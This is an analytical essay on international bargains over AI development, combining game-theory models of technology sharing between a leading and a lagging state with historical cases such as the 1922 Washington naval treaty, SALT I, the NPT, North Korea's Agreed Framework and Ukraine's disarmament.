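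This is why the bargain fails if the loser of the race loses 1 a period instead of 4. The laggard would then accept the bargain at any gap, since it has less to fear from defeat, but the leader would not share at any gap. Lower stakes don't make a deal easier here because the laggard offers restraint in return for sharing, and the leader values that restraint less when it has less to lose.

The Goldilocks effect appears only in some versions of the model. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops its research anyway, so the leader gives it nothing. If accidents would do enough harm, the leader will share no matter how far behind the laggard is, to keep it from doing research. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, the states race however large or small the gap is. Where the effect holds, a leader that builds up its lead before opening talks,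 hoping to negotiate from a stronger position, may find that the laggard no longer believes its promise to share.

### When cash fails and when only cash works

Stafford and Trager also considered a leader that pays the laggard to stay out of the race. This money flows in the opposite direction from the payments discussed so far, because the leader is buying restraint instead of selling technology.

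A single payment fails because the laggard can take the money and continue its research. Regular payments avoid this, but the leader's reason to keep paying weakens over time. While the laggard does no research and receives no knowledge, the leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap grows. Once the gap is so wide that the laggard would give up the race even without payment, the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and would start racing just before that point. The leader, expecting this, would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so both states expect the deal to fail from the start.

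Sharing technology prevents this because the laggard keeps up. Its threat to return to the race stays as strong as it was at the start, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing. When discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off, sharing works where cash fails. If discoveries are rare, cash can work too, because the laggard can expect many payments before the gap grows wide enough to end them.

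Stafford and Trager also found cases in which only cash works, and the worked case suggests how they arise. A laggard that is far behind would still do research there, because its discoveries are worth more to it than they cost. By a rough calculation, the laggard gains about 2.2 a period from this research and the leader loses about 3.7. The leader could therefore pay the laggard 3 every period to stop, and both would be better off than in a race. The leader would have reason to keep paying, since the laggard would never drop out by itself. But the leader would not share a discovery worth 8.6, because that is too much to give up at once for the sake of continued cooperation.

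Hosted access, which Stafford and Trager mention as another way to compensate a laggard, probably resembles cash in this respect. But a laggard that stops its own research and relies on the leader's models may lose the ability to return to the race. The leader could then cut off access at little risk, and a laggard that expected this would not agree to stop.

### Cheating in secret

So far each state can see what the other does. Stafford and Trager removed this assumption for one side at a time.

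In the first variation, the laggard can do research in secret. Making full use of its findings would expose the research, as would an accident. If the research succeeds, the laggard may overtake the leader, and if not, it still receives the leader's discoveries. For some parameter values the temptation to cheat is too great, so the leader never agrees to share. For others the laggard prefers to keep its promise even though nobody can check, because secret research costs money and an honest laggard gets the leader's knowledge for free. This can happen when transformative AI is many periods away or when accidents are likely or harmful.

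In the other variation, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so it can no longer insist on one old discovery for each new one. Instead, the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This can work if transformative AI is unlikely to come soon and if ordinary discoveries are moderate in both frequency and value. But the gap between the two states now depends on the leader's luck. If the leader finds nothing for a long time, the laggard catches up and the leader has nothing left to hand over. The laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal collapses even though both states were honest.

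Both results show that a tech-sharing bargain does not always need a verification right, but they leave open whether it could survive if neither state could see what the other was doing. Two rival intelligence services are closer to that situation.

### How well the model fits AI in late 2026

The model has only two players. The United States and China may be the leading AI powers, but a laggard that gives up its research can still learn from others, for instance from AI models with public weights. A leader that offers only older knowledge may therefore be offering much that the laggard could get without the deal, which weakens the threat to stop sharing. The leader also gains less from one rival's restraint if a third state continues the race. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a possible agreement between the two powers to declare large training runs would depend on other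 states, because they host chips, cloud services and training capacity.

The model's assumption of a finish line is harder to judge. In the model, play stops once a state reaches transformative AI, and nobody knows beforehand which discovery will bring it. That uncertainty fits 2026 well, but no one knows whether such a moment will come or whether leads will remain temporary. If leads remain temporary, the laggard's restraint never wins the leader a lasting victory, and the situation moves towards the low-stakes case, in which the leader refuses to share. If there is a finish line, the laggard cannot punish the leader once it is crossed. The laggard would keep the knowledge it had already received, but any promise about how the leader would use its new power would depend on the leader's goodwill.

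Daley argues that when the stakes are so high that a lead could become permanent, the leader has no incentive to join a monitoring agreement, because early warning helps the laggard respond. This appears to contradict Stafford and Trager's view that high stakes make the leader more willing to cooperate, but they consider a different agreement. Their tech-sharing bargain removes the leader's rival from the race, while an exchange of warnings leaves the rival free to continue.

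The third assumption is that both states can count discoveries. Real AI research has no standard unit of discovery, and one new training method may matter more than a hundred small improvements. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A date is easy to agree on, but a fixed lag does not keep the gap constant, because a one-year lead is a bigger advantage when research speeds up. Computing power is easier to observe, but Daley points out that more efficient training produces more capability from the same amount of it. Some models also gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run.

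Better measurement could also bring risks. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) models states that can gain speed in a race by giving up safety. When these states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they are close. Public information generally makes the race safer than private information, except when a small lead in performance is very likely to decide it. Two states that measured the gap between them in order to negotiate might therefore find it too small for a bargain and race more recklessly than before.

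### What inspectors would learn

If a laggard would profit from secret research, the leader will want to inspect. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to such agreements is that inspection reveals too much. An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly arm, and a rival offers it a reward for restraint, which the rival withdraws if it catches the state cheating. Suppose that a secret programme costs 1 a period and has a 10 per cent chance of success, that success is worth 100 more than being caught, and that the reward is 20. Leaving discounting aside, the programme brings an average gain of 9 before counting any loss of the reward. The state loses the reward if the programme succeeds, because its new weapons then become known, or if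 inspectors detect the programme first. To deter cheating, inspectors must have at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

The security requirement limits how much inspection a deal can include. If inspection reveals so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or by building up its own arms, that state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns, so inspection replaces one commitment problem with another. If the limit is below the minimum needed to deter cheating, no level of inspection will work. If inspection did not create this danger, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could allow more inspection.

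Coe and Vaynman tested the argument against several negotiations. In one, after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

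Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed the inspections that limits on aircraft and armies would have required, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material were.

The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s show that careful design of inspections can help. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had also concluded that inspections would embarrass its military more than weaken it, and the treaty followed in 1987.

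These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the problem is not rare. The cases are weaker evidence of how often it was the decisive obstacle to a deal, since governments that do not want one can also use security as an excuse.

AI data centres seem likely to raise the same difficulty. According to Daley, a monitor who checks the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which facilities do military work. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubts about its compliance, and the doubts lead to demands for more access. AI tools make this worse by helping the inspecting state infer more from data it collected for another purpose.

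A laggard in a tech-sharing bargain has particular reason to refuse such access, because it has already agreed to come second and would be exposing its weaknesses to the state that is going to win.

### Lump sums and instalments

Spreading payments over time can solve part of the commitment problem. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) models a strong state that threatens a weaker one with war. A steady stream of payments can keep the peace, because the strong state would lose future payments if it attacked and the weaker state would face war if it stopped paying. A single large payment does not buy lasting peace, because the strong state can take it and make the same threat again.

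This holds even if each payment makes the strong state stronger, provided that both states value every unit of money equally. In one illustration, the strong state would gain 1 a period from a war if it had received no payments, and more as payments strengthened it. The payments then rise over time but never exceed about 1.62.

Instalments can fail if each loss hurts more than the last. In another of Schwarz and Sonin's examples, war would always bring the strong state 2 more per period than it currently receives, so no level of payment satisfies it for long. The weaker state would rather fight early than face ever larger demands. A leader that shares AI with a laggard in exchange for restraint could be in a similar position if each transfer increased the damage the laggard could do by breaking the agreement.

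When a laggard pays for AI over time, the leader has reason to worry about the later instalments, because each transfer makes the laggard stronger and, by Proposition 7, a stronger laggard will pay less. This favours payment in advance, but a laggard that pays everything in advance has to trust the leader to go on sharing. The two states can reduce both risks by trading small amounts of technology for small payments, many times over, and by including in each price the bargaining power the laggard will gain from that transfer.

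Small steps also make each promise easier to keep. Princeton SPIA's *When Do Side Payments Between Countries Generate Positive Results*, an account of research by Ethan Kapstein, reports that both sides are more likely to honor the terms of a side payment when its political and economic burdens are light. It adds that states discount promises of payment because no binding agreement backs them.

However, knowledge is harder to divide than money. In Stafford and Trager's worked case, the leader could accept paying 3 a period but not giving up a discovery worth 8.6 at once. A leader might divide a discovery into smaller parts, but some methods are of little use until the recipient has the last part, which then shifts the balance of power suddenly, as the river crossing does in Fearon's example.

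Punishments also work better in small steps. Schwarz and Sonin found that a state gains much more bargaining power if it can carry out a threat a little at a time. Their example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade England. Publishing them all would have embarrassed the king but also ruined d'Eon, so the threat was hard to believe. D'Eon published a few hints instead, and France gave in, granting an allowance and permission to stay in England. If a leader could respond to a minor breach only by ending all cooperation, its threat would also be hard to believe, because carrying it out would restart the race the leader had made side payments to avoid. Delaying the next transfer would hurt the leader much less, so the laggard would be more likely to believe that threat.

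## Package deals between rival great powers, 1902 to 1986

The best-documented package deal from this period is the naval treaty that the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington on 6 February 1922. Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than the United States and the British Empire, which in return gave up the right to build new bases in much of the western Pacific.

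### Battleships for bases

The United States and Japan continued their wartime shipbuilding programmes after 1918, and Britain had to try to match them. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington Conference in November 1921 with a plan to stop building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for ten years and to fix American, British and Japanese tonnage in the ratio 10:10:6, or 5:5:3. Japan wanted 10:10:7. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the Japanese navy had calculated that it needed at least 70 per cent of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The American navy had made a similar estimate, so it insisted on limiting Japan to 60 per cent.

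At the final treaty's tonnages, the difference between 60 and 70 per cent was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Yet both navies thought this difference could decide a war, and a compromise at 65 per cent would still have left Japan below the level it thought safe. Fearon finds little evidence that fear of later military danger or economic extortion drove the trade talks between the United States and the European Community that Grieco studied, but the Japanese navy's calculation did reflect such a fear.

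Pell, in *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American diplomatic record from 1936, quotes the minutes of talks in early December 1921 between Hughes, Arthur Balfour of Britain and Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation. Kato believed Japan was entitled to 70 per cent, and asked the others how he could justify 60 to his own people. He said news of American fortifications in the Pacific always alarmed the Japanese, so it would help if the United States agreed not to add to its bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. In return, Japan would leave Formosa (now Taiwan) and some smaller islands unfortified. Kato warned that even then he would find it hard to accept 60 per cent.

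Hughes suggested a weaker arrangement in which either country could fortify its islands, but the other could then cancel the whole naval agreement. He would consider a freeze on bases only if Japan accepted both the naval limits and the Four-Power Treaty, in which the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's Pacific possessions.

*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, contains the text of the naval treaty, including its limits for the three main powers.

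| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept at first | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Eventual limit on capital ships | 525,000 tons | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons |
| Limit on aircraft carriers | 135,000 tons | 135,000 tons | 81,000 tons |

Article XIX of the treaty barred new bases and fortifications, and any increase in repair facilities or coast defences, in the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Japan's outlying islands. The ban did not cover Hawaii, Singapore or the Japanese home islands.

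Kato also won a smaller concession, which let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, a battleship that had just entered service, instead of scrapping it. In exchange, the treaty let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones, while both scrapped older ships. Compensating the other powers in ships preserved the ratio but left all three navies with more tonnage.

### Why a limit on bases could repay a limit on ships

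*Some Effects of the Washington Conference on American Naval Strategy* (Schofield, 1923), a lecture by an American navy captain, describes how much a fleet depended on its bases. After crossing the Pacific, an American fleet would need a protected harbour where it could refuel. Schofield put the fleet and its supply ships at no fewer than 600 vessels, and said that the nearest real naval base to the Philippines would be San Francisco. If Japan occupied Manila Bay first, the Americans would have to use their few ships against Japan's large army to win a harbour, and might lose their superiority at sea in the process.

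A rough calculation shows how this could make up for Japan's lower ratio. Japan's 315,000 tons were 60 per cent of the American allowance of 525,000. If the voyage and the fight for a harbour put a seventh of the American tonnage out of action, 450,000 tons would remain, and Japan would have the 70 per cent it had asked for without building another ship. The New Zealand delegate's report on the conference, held by the National Library of New Zealand, described the purpose of Article XIX similarly, as stopping any of the three powers from using new bases to reduce the "effective distance" between itself and the others.

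Each side could therefore think itself ahead. The United States kept a large lead in total tonnage, while Japan, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, gained naval dominance in the western Pacific. Hughes also thought the concession gave up little, because he believed Congress would refuse to pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. If he was right, Japan mostly gained certainty, since it could not know what a later Congress would do. A state can sometimes compensate a rival by formally giving up an option it never expected to use.

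The American navy thought the United States had given up a lot. Schofield complained that the country had surrendered its new ships and its right to build bases in return for better international feeling, and that nobody had given it anything. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) reports that the navy's senior advisory board opposed any limit on bases the fleet would need on its way to the western Pacific.

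Britain also accepted less than its existing strength might have earned. The Japanese delegation had first put the strengths of the British, American and Japanese navies at 147:100:70.5, but Britain agreed to parity with the United States because it expected to come third if the naval race continued. The treaty also left the number of cruisers unlimited, and Britain needed cruisers more than the others did to protect its empire's long sea routes.

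### Whether the base freeze was decisive

Braisted says the diplomats inserted Article XIX to win Japan's acceptance of the ratio. Japan also had other reasons to sign. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), republished by Teaching American History, says Japan had recently been spending almost half of its national revenue on its navy, compared with less than a tenth in the United States. Takahashi Korekiyo, the Japanese prime minister, wanted to spend more on education and infrastructure, and Kato thought avoiding war with the United States was the essence of national defence.

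According to a December 1921 press report, also in the National Library of New Zealand, Tokyo had cabled Kato instructions to accept the American ratio and try to get the fortifications in Hawaii and the Philippines reduced. If the report was accurate, Japan might have signed without a freeze, and Kato may have exaggerated his difficulties to get better terms. The freeze probably mattered more inside Japan, where Kato had to overcome vigorous protests from naval officers and needed a concession to show them.

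Historians also disagree about how much the package included. Braisted doubts that the agreements signed in Washington depended closely on one another, and sees only slender connections between the naval talks and those about China. He seems right about China, but the minutes Pell quotes show that Hughes tied the base freeze to the naval limits and the Four-Power Treaty.

The arms race also moved to ships that the treaty did not limit in number. By 1923 the United States had ten modern cruisers, totaling 76,500 tons, while Japan had 28 built or planned, totaling 178,900 tons. Schofield added that Japan had increased the range of its new cruisers and submarines immediately after the conference, because neither side could now count on distant bases. Each power thus had a reason to look for substitutes for what it had given up, and those substitutes could upset the balance again. Limiting an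 AI laggard's chips would similarly encourage it to look for methods that need fewer of them.

### How the bargain ended

Many Japanese naval officers still saw the ratio as a humiliation, despite the local advantage it gave Japan, and they began to challenge the treaty in 1930. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, announced that Japan had given notice to end it. Japan's ambassador, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government's basic policy was to discontinue the ratio system. The treaty expired on 31 December 1936, the earliest date its terms allowed, after a little over 13 years in force. Parties to an AI bargain could not safely assume that its terms would remain suitable for that long.

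The base freeze expired with the ship limits. Britain had suggested renewing the freeze (Article XIX) by itself, and American officials met in 1936 to discuss the idea. The army considered the Philippines indefensible, and Admiral Standley thought it absurd to talk of fortifying them after 38 years of failing to do so, so the United States would have given up little by renewing. The officials still rejected the idea, because the freeze had been an American concession within a wider settlement and Japan had already rejected another part of it. One official said it would be unwise to grant the concession again without receiving another in return.

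Each half of the package therefore depended on the other, as Hughes had intended. But the treaty's effects would last for a time after it ended, because neither a fleet nor a major base can be built in a few months. A state compensated by a delay in its rival's plans keeps some of the benefit after the agreement ends.

### Economic favours within an alliance

The Washington settlement also ended the alliance that Britain and Japan had formed in 1902. Davis (2009), in *Linkage Diplomacy*, studied how the two allies combined economic and security bargaining. Britain gave Japan favourable economic treatment to strengthen the alliance, but struggled to keep granting one-sided benefits to a country that competed with British firms. Davis concludes that a government is more likely to offer an economic side payment when it will not hurt the ruling party's key interests, and more likely to use the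 security relationship to extract economic concessions when the legislature gets involved.

The clearest example came in 1910 and 1911, when Japan proposed higher tariffs on British goods. British textile manufacturers wanted Britain to retaliate. The British ambassador told the Japanese prime minister, Katsura Taro, that the dispute was making the alliance unpopular and that Britain would have to consider this when the alliance came up for renewal. Katsura replied that Japan could modify its proposal. Japan still raised its tariffs overall, but gave British merchants better terms, and the two countries renewed the alliance.

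Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, disputes Davis's reading and sees real linkage only between 1907 and 1911, because in the early years each country gained enough from the alliance itself to need no economic inducement. Musgrave also argues that the British threat may have saved the alliance, because Parliament would not have accepted Japan's original tariff. On either reading, the episode gives little support to the idea that Britain could simply buy Japanese cooperation.

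The alliance lasted about two decades, but its value to the two partners changed. *Anglo-Japanese alliance*, a collection of research papers, describes the 1911 treaty as the weakest of the alliance's three treaties. By then, one of Britain's main aims was to protect its Pacific dominions, possibly against Japan itself. An economic payment to an ally would have become harder to justify as that ally began to look like a rival.

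### Linkage in the period of détente

From 1969, President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger made linkage a general policy toward the Soviet Union. They wanted progress on arms control and trade to depend on Soviet restraint elsewhere, above all in Vietnam and the Middle East. This policy was less precise than the exchange of 1922, because the two sides did not agree on how much trade the Soviets would get for a given degree of restraint.

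Nixon and Kissinger had more leverage over Japan, which relied on American protection and wanted to recover Okinawa. Musgrave describes how, in a secret understanding in 1969, they tied the island's return to limits on Japanese textile exports. For almost two years, domestic opposition stopped Prime Minister Sato Eisaku from delivering the limits. Nixon then set a deadline of 15 October 1971, and Japan signed that day. The Senate approved the return of Okinawa in November. A cabinet member suggested winning similar limits from Taiwan and other exporters by threatening to reduce American forces, but Nixon refused because a dispute over Taiwan's security might disturb his secret approach to China.

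The main result with the Soviet Union was SALT I, the first agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which the two sides signed in May 1972. It combined a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles with a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. However, the United States had more long-range bombers and was fitting many of its missiles with several warheads each, and the freeze limited neither. American negotiators could accept fewer launchers because the United States was ahead in these other categories.

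The arrangement was hard to defend at home. Senator Henry Jackson objected to the unequal launcher numbers, and Congress passed his resolution urging that no later treaty leave the United States with lower levels of intercontinental forces. When a state accepts compensation in a different kind of weapon, experts may consider the whole balance fair, but critics can point to the one number that looks worse.

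Fearon argues that the terms, more than monitoring, were the main obstacle to SALT I. By then each side could use satellites to count the other's missiles, so the Soviet Union did not have to admit inspectors. The hard questions were how many defensive systems to allow and where, which offensive missiles to count, and how many each side could have. Fearon adds that when American military leaders complained about monitoring, their real objection was often to the terms.

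Monitoring had mattered more before satellites. The two powers had spent six years negotiating over a complete ban on nuclear tests, disagreeing about the number and conduct of inspections. In 1963 they settled for a ban that excluded underground tests, because each side could easily detect violations of it. Fearon therefore warns against generalizing from negotiations that took place. If governments expect that they could not enforce any deal, they may never negotiate seriously, and historians will have no talks to study.

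The evidence on package deals has the same selection problem. The Washington treaty is well known partly because the exchange was explicit and the powers signed it. It shows how one limit can compensate for another, but not whether Japan would have signed without that compensation. Nor can a few famous cases establish how often such offers succeed. Larger samples are better suited to that question, though they too may miss bargains that nobody attempted.

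### A condition that Moscow rejected

In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement. Moscow promised to pay $722 million by 2001 to settle its wartime Lend-Lease debt, and the Nixon administration promised to seek the same tariff treatment for Soviet goods as for those of most other countries. All but $48 million of the payment depended on that treatment. The administration also made Moscow eligible for American government credits.

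Congress then changed the terms. The Jackson-Vanik amendment denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its immediate purpose was to help Soviet Jews who wanted to leave. Kissinger tried to settle the matter through private assurances, but Senator Jackson announced that he expected at least 60,000 exit visas a year. Congress also limited new credits to $300 million over four years, far less than Soviet leaders had hoped for.

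The amendment became law in January 1975, and within days the Soviet government refused to bring the trade agreement into force. Congress had demanded more of the Soviet Union while reducing what it would receive. It had also turned a concession that Moscow could make quietly into a public condition on how it governed its citizens. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, although part of that fall came before the refusal.

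The arms agreements survived the failure of the trade agreement. Both countries continued to observe the launcher freeze after it expired in 1977, and the treaty on missile defence lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Although Kissinger had presented détente as a connected whole, the arms agreements did not legally depend on the trade agreement. This gave each side less leverage, but it also meant that one agreement could fail without ending the others. By contrast, Japan's rejection of the naval ratio had also ended the base freeze.

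### Reagan's promise to share missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union stood to lose if it worked, because a country with a good enough defence could strike first and then stop the few missiles its enemy had left. Reagan offered to share the technology so that neither side would be exposed.

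In July 1986, Reagan wrote to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposing that both sides limit themselves to research and testing for five years. After that, a country that wanted to deploy defences would have to offer a plan for sharing their benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks produced no agreement, either side could deploy after giving six months' notice, so the side that was behind had no guarantee of receiving anything.

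Reagan repeated the promise to Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously, because the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. He wanted testing confined to laboratories for ten years instead, which would have stopped the gap from opening. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement, although the two had come close to agreeing on very large cuts in nuclear weapons. In February 1987 Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over defences, and the two sides signed a treaty on those missiles that December.

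Gorbachev had good reasons for doubt even if Reagan was sincere. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, long before a working system existed. A later president would face a commitment problem, because sharing would mean giving up an advantage that the United States had already paid for and could show the Soviet Union how to defeat the American system. An AI leader that promises to share a future breakthrough would face the same doubts. Gorbachev judged Reagan's offer by what the United States was already refusing to sell, so an AI leader could make its promise more believable by sharing something useful at once and relaxing its controls on less sensitive technology.

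## Nuclear deals that traded technology or money for restraint

Reagan had offered Gorbachev a technology that did not yet exist, but other nuclear bargains offered benefits that states could deliver at once or within a few years, such as reactors, fuel and access to trade. The largest of these bargains is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968. It recognises only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and gain a right to share in civilian nuclear technology.

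In most of these deals, the stronger side gives technology or money in return for restraint, as the leader does in Stafford and Trager's model of technology sharing. Ukraine's position when it disarmed was closer to that of an AI leader, because it gave a rival something of military value and had to decide what would compensate for the loss.

### How civilian technology entered the Non-Proliferation Treaty

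By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should forbid transferring nuclear weapons to states without them. Many of those states, including allies of the superpowers, objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. Stafford and Trager recount that the objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a bomb within a decade.

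In its *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the U.S. State Department asked other governments to support the draft that the two superpowers had submitted in Geneva on 24 August 1967. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* describes how Mexico responded in September with articles designed to appeal to states without nuclear weapons. Mexico's version of Article IV, which American diplomats cabled to the State Department, gave technically advanced members a "duty to contribute" to peaceful uses of nuclear energy. A later draft, cabled by the U.S. Mission Geneva, softened this duty to a statement that they "shall also cooperate".

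The final article kept the softer verb but covered more than the two drafts, which mentioned only the exchange of information. Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), members also undertake to facilitate the exchange of equipment and materials. The article sets no quantity, date or penalty, so a member that thinks it has received too little has no specific commitment to cite.

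Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. In return, the inspections must avoid hampering the inspected state's economic or technological development.

Article V of the treaty also promised members without nuclear weapons the use of nuclear explosives for peaceful projects, at a price that excluded research costs. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to use these explosives to dig canals and harbours. The idea fell out of favour and no member ever received a device, which shows that promised technology can lose its value before it is delivered.

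### Whether the treaty was a trade

The political scientist Dane Swango rejects the common reading of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as an exchange of civilian technology for restraint (reviewed in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015, *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*). He argues that Article IV, which covers civilian nuclear cooperation, demanded little of the United States, because it was already helping other countries with nuclear energy and meant to continue wherever this served its broader interests. It was also willing to help some countries that stayed outside the treaty, so they didn't need to sign to get reactors. The offer also appealed most to countries with no nuclear industry, while the United States worried about countries that had one and could build a bomb without help.

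The treaty's text partly supports Swango. Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under inspection, but does not forbid sales to non-members. Article IV only calls for special attention to members. British records also suggest that the negotiators argued far more about inspections and nuclear weapons within NATO than about peaceful uses.

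Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to winning support, whatever the Americans intended. The superpowers revised their draft because other states demanded something in return, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968 only after these revisions. Jane Vaynman, one of the reviewers, reads Swango as partly agreeing, since he accepts that the promise helped make the treaty possible even though few people expected anyone to keep it.

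Swango seems right that the offer of aid gave the most worrying states little reason to join. West Germany and Japan already had nuclear industries and American military protection. They probably valued the articles less for the aid than for limiting the harm that inspections and export rules could do to their industries. India, which had a nuclear industry but no American military protection, never joined.

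India's 1974 nuclear test also changed the terms for other countries. The device used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran with American heavy water. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor and what its scientists had learned from it. According to the Belfer Center's summary of research by Gibbons, most major suppliers then began to help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements, and this persuaded some states to join the NPT. The exchange that Swango could not find in the 1968 policy therefore emerged several years later, once most major suppliers refused to help countries that stayed out.

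In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and nine have done so, though alliances and the threat of sanctions also account for some of this restraint. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, mentions a continuing dispute over whether peaceful nuclear assistance led some states to build weapons they otherwise would not have. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice, and the treaty does not require it to return what it has received.

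### Reactors and oil for North Korea

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in January 2003. It had signed the Agreed Framework with the United States on 21 October 1994. According to KEDO, the international consortium that carried out the deal, North Korea agreed to freeze a working 5-megawatt reactor, a partly built plutonium extraction plant, and unfinished reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts.

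The United States promised in return to arrange for two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each. It chose light-water reactors because the plutonium in their spent fuel is much less useful for weapons, and because operators must shut them down to refuel, which makes diversion easier to notice. North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil until the first reactor was ready. The *Agreed Framework* (PA-X Peace Agreements Database) required deliveries to begin within three months and reach 500,000 tons a year.

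The oil was supposed to replace the energy North Korea lost by freezing its reactors. By a rough calculation, a power station burning 500,000 tons of oil a year produces about 220 megawatts continuously, close to what all three frozen reactors would have produced if they had run most of the time. Only the smallest worked in 1994, so the oil mainly compensated North Korea for power from reactors it had not finished. That is the right baseline if North Korea would have finished them without a deal.

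The deal left the hardest steps for later. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* lays out the order, with the freeze first, then inspections to account for all of North Korea's nuclear material, and finally the dismantling of the old reactors. North Korea did not have to allow full inspections until much of the new construction was complete, and KEDO would not deliver the key nuclear parts until the inspectors were satisfied.

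President Clinton promised to use the full powers of his office to arrange the reactors and the oil (*US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, 1994). But most of the money had to come from other countries. South Korea agreed to pay about 70 per cent of the reactors' estimated cost of $4.6 billion, Japan promised about $1 billion, and Congress had to approve funding for the American share of the oil. Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won control of Congress. Spreading the cost made a large payment possible, but it also gave more governments and legislatures the power to delay it.

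The freeze held for eight years, with inspectors present, while oil shipments often came late and the new reactors fell far behind schedule. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a route to the bomb that did not need the frozen reactors. KEDO suspended the oil the following month. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and a month later announced that it was leaving the NPT. It then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods that had been in storage throughout the freeze, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. By then KEDO had abandoned the new reactors, on which its members had spent about $1.5 billion.

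The payments had a lasting effect. North Korea never finished its two larger reactors, which could have produced far more plutonium than the small one.

### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Moscow still controlled the launch codes. Taking over the weapons would have required time and a lot of money, and would have risked isolating Ukraine from both Russia and the West. Ukraine's position without a deal was therefore weaker than the number of warheads suggests.

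The American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed in Moscow on 14 January 1994 that Ukraine would send all the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia for dismantling, and Russia would send back fuel for Ukraine's power reactors. In the first ten months, Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads and Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Ukrainian representatives would watch Russia dismantle those warheads. Russia also agreed privately to cancel part of Ukraine's oil and gas debt, as payment for the uranium in shorter-range weapons that Ukraine had already given up. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to help with the costs and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling.

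Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances in Budapest on 5 December 1994. They promised to respect its existing borders, not to use force against it, and to consult if anyone questioned these commitments, but none promised to defend it. Ukraine joined the NPT the same day, and the last nuclear warheads had left the country by June 1996.

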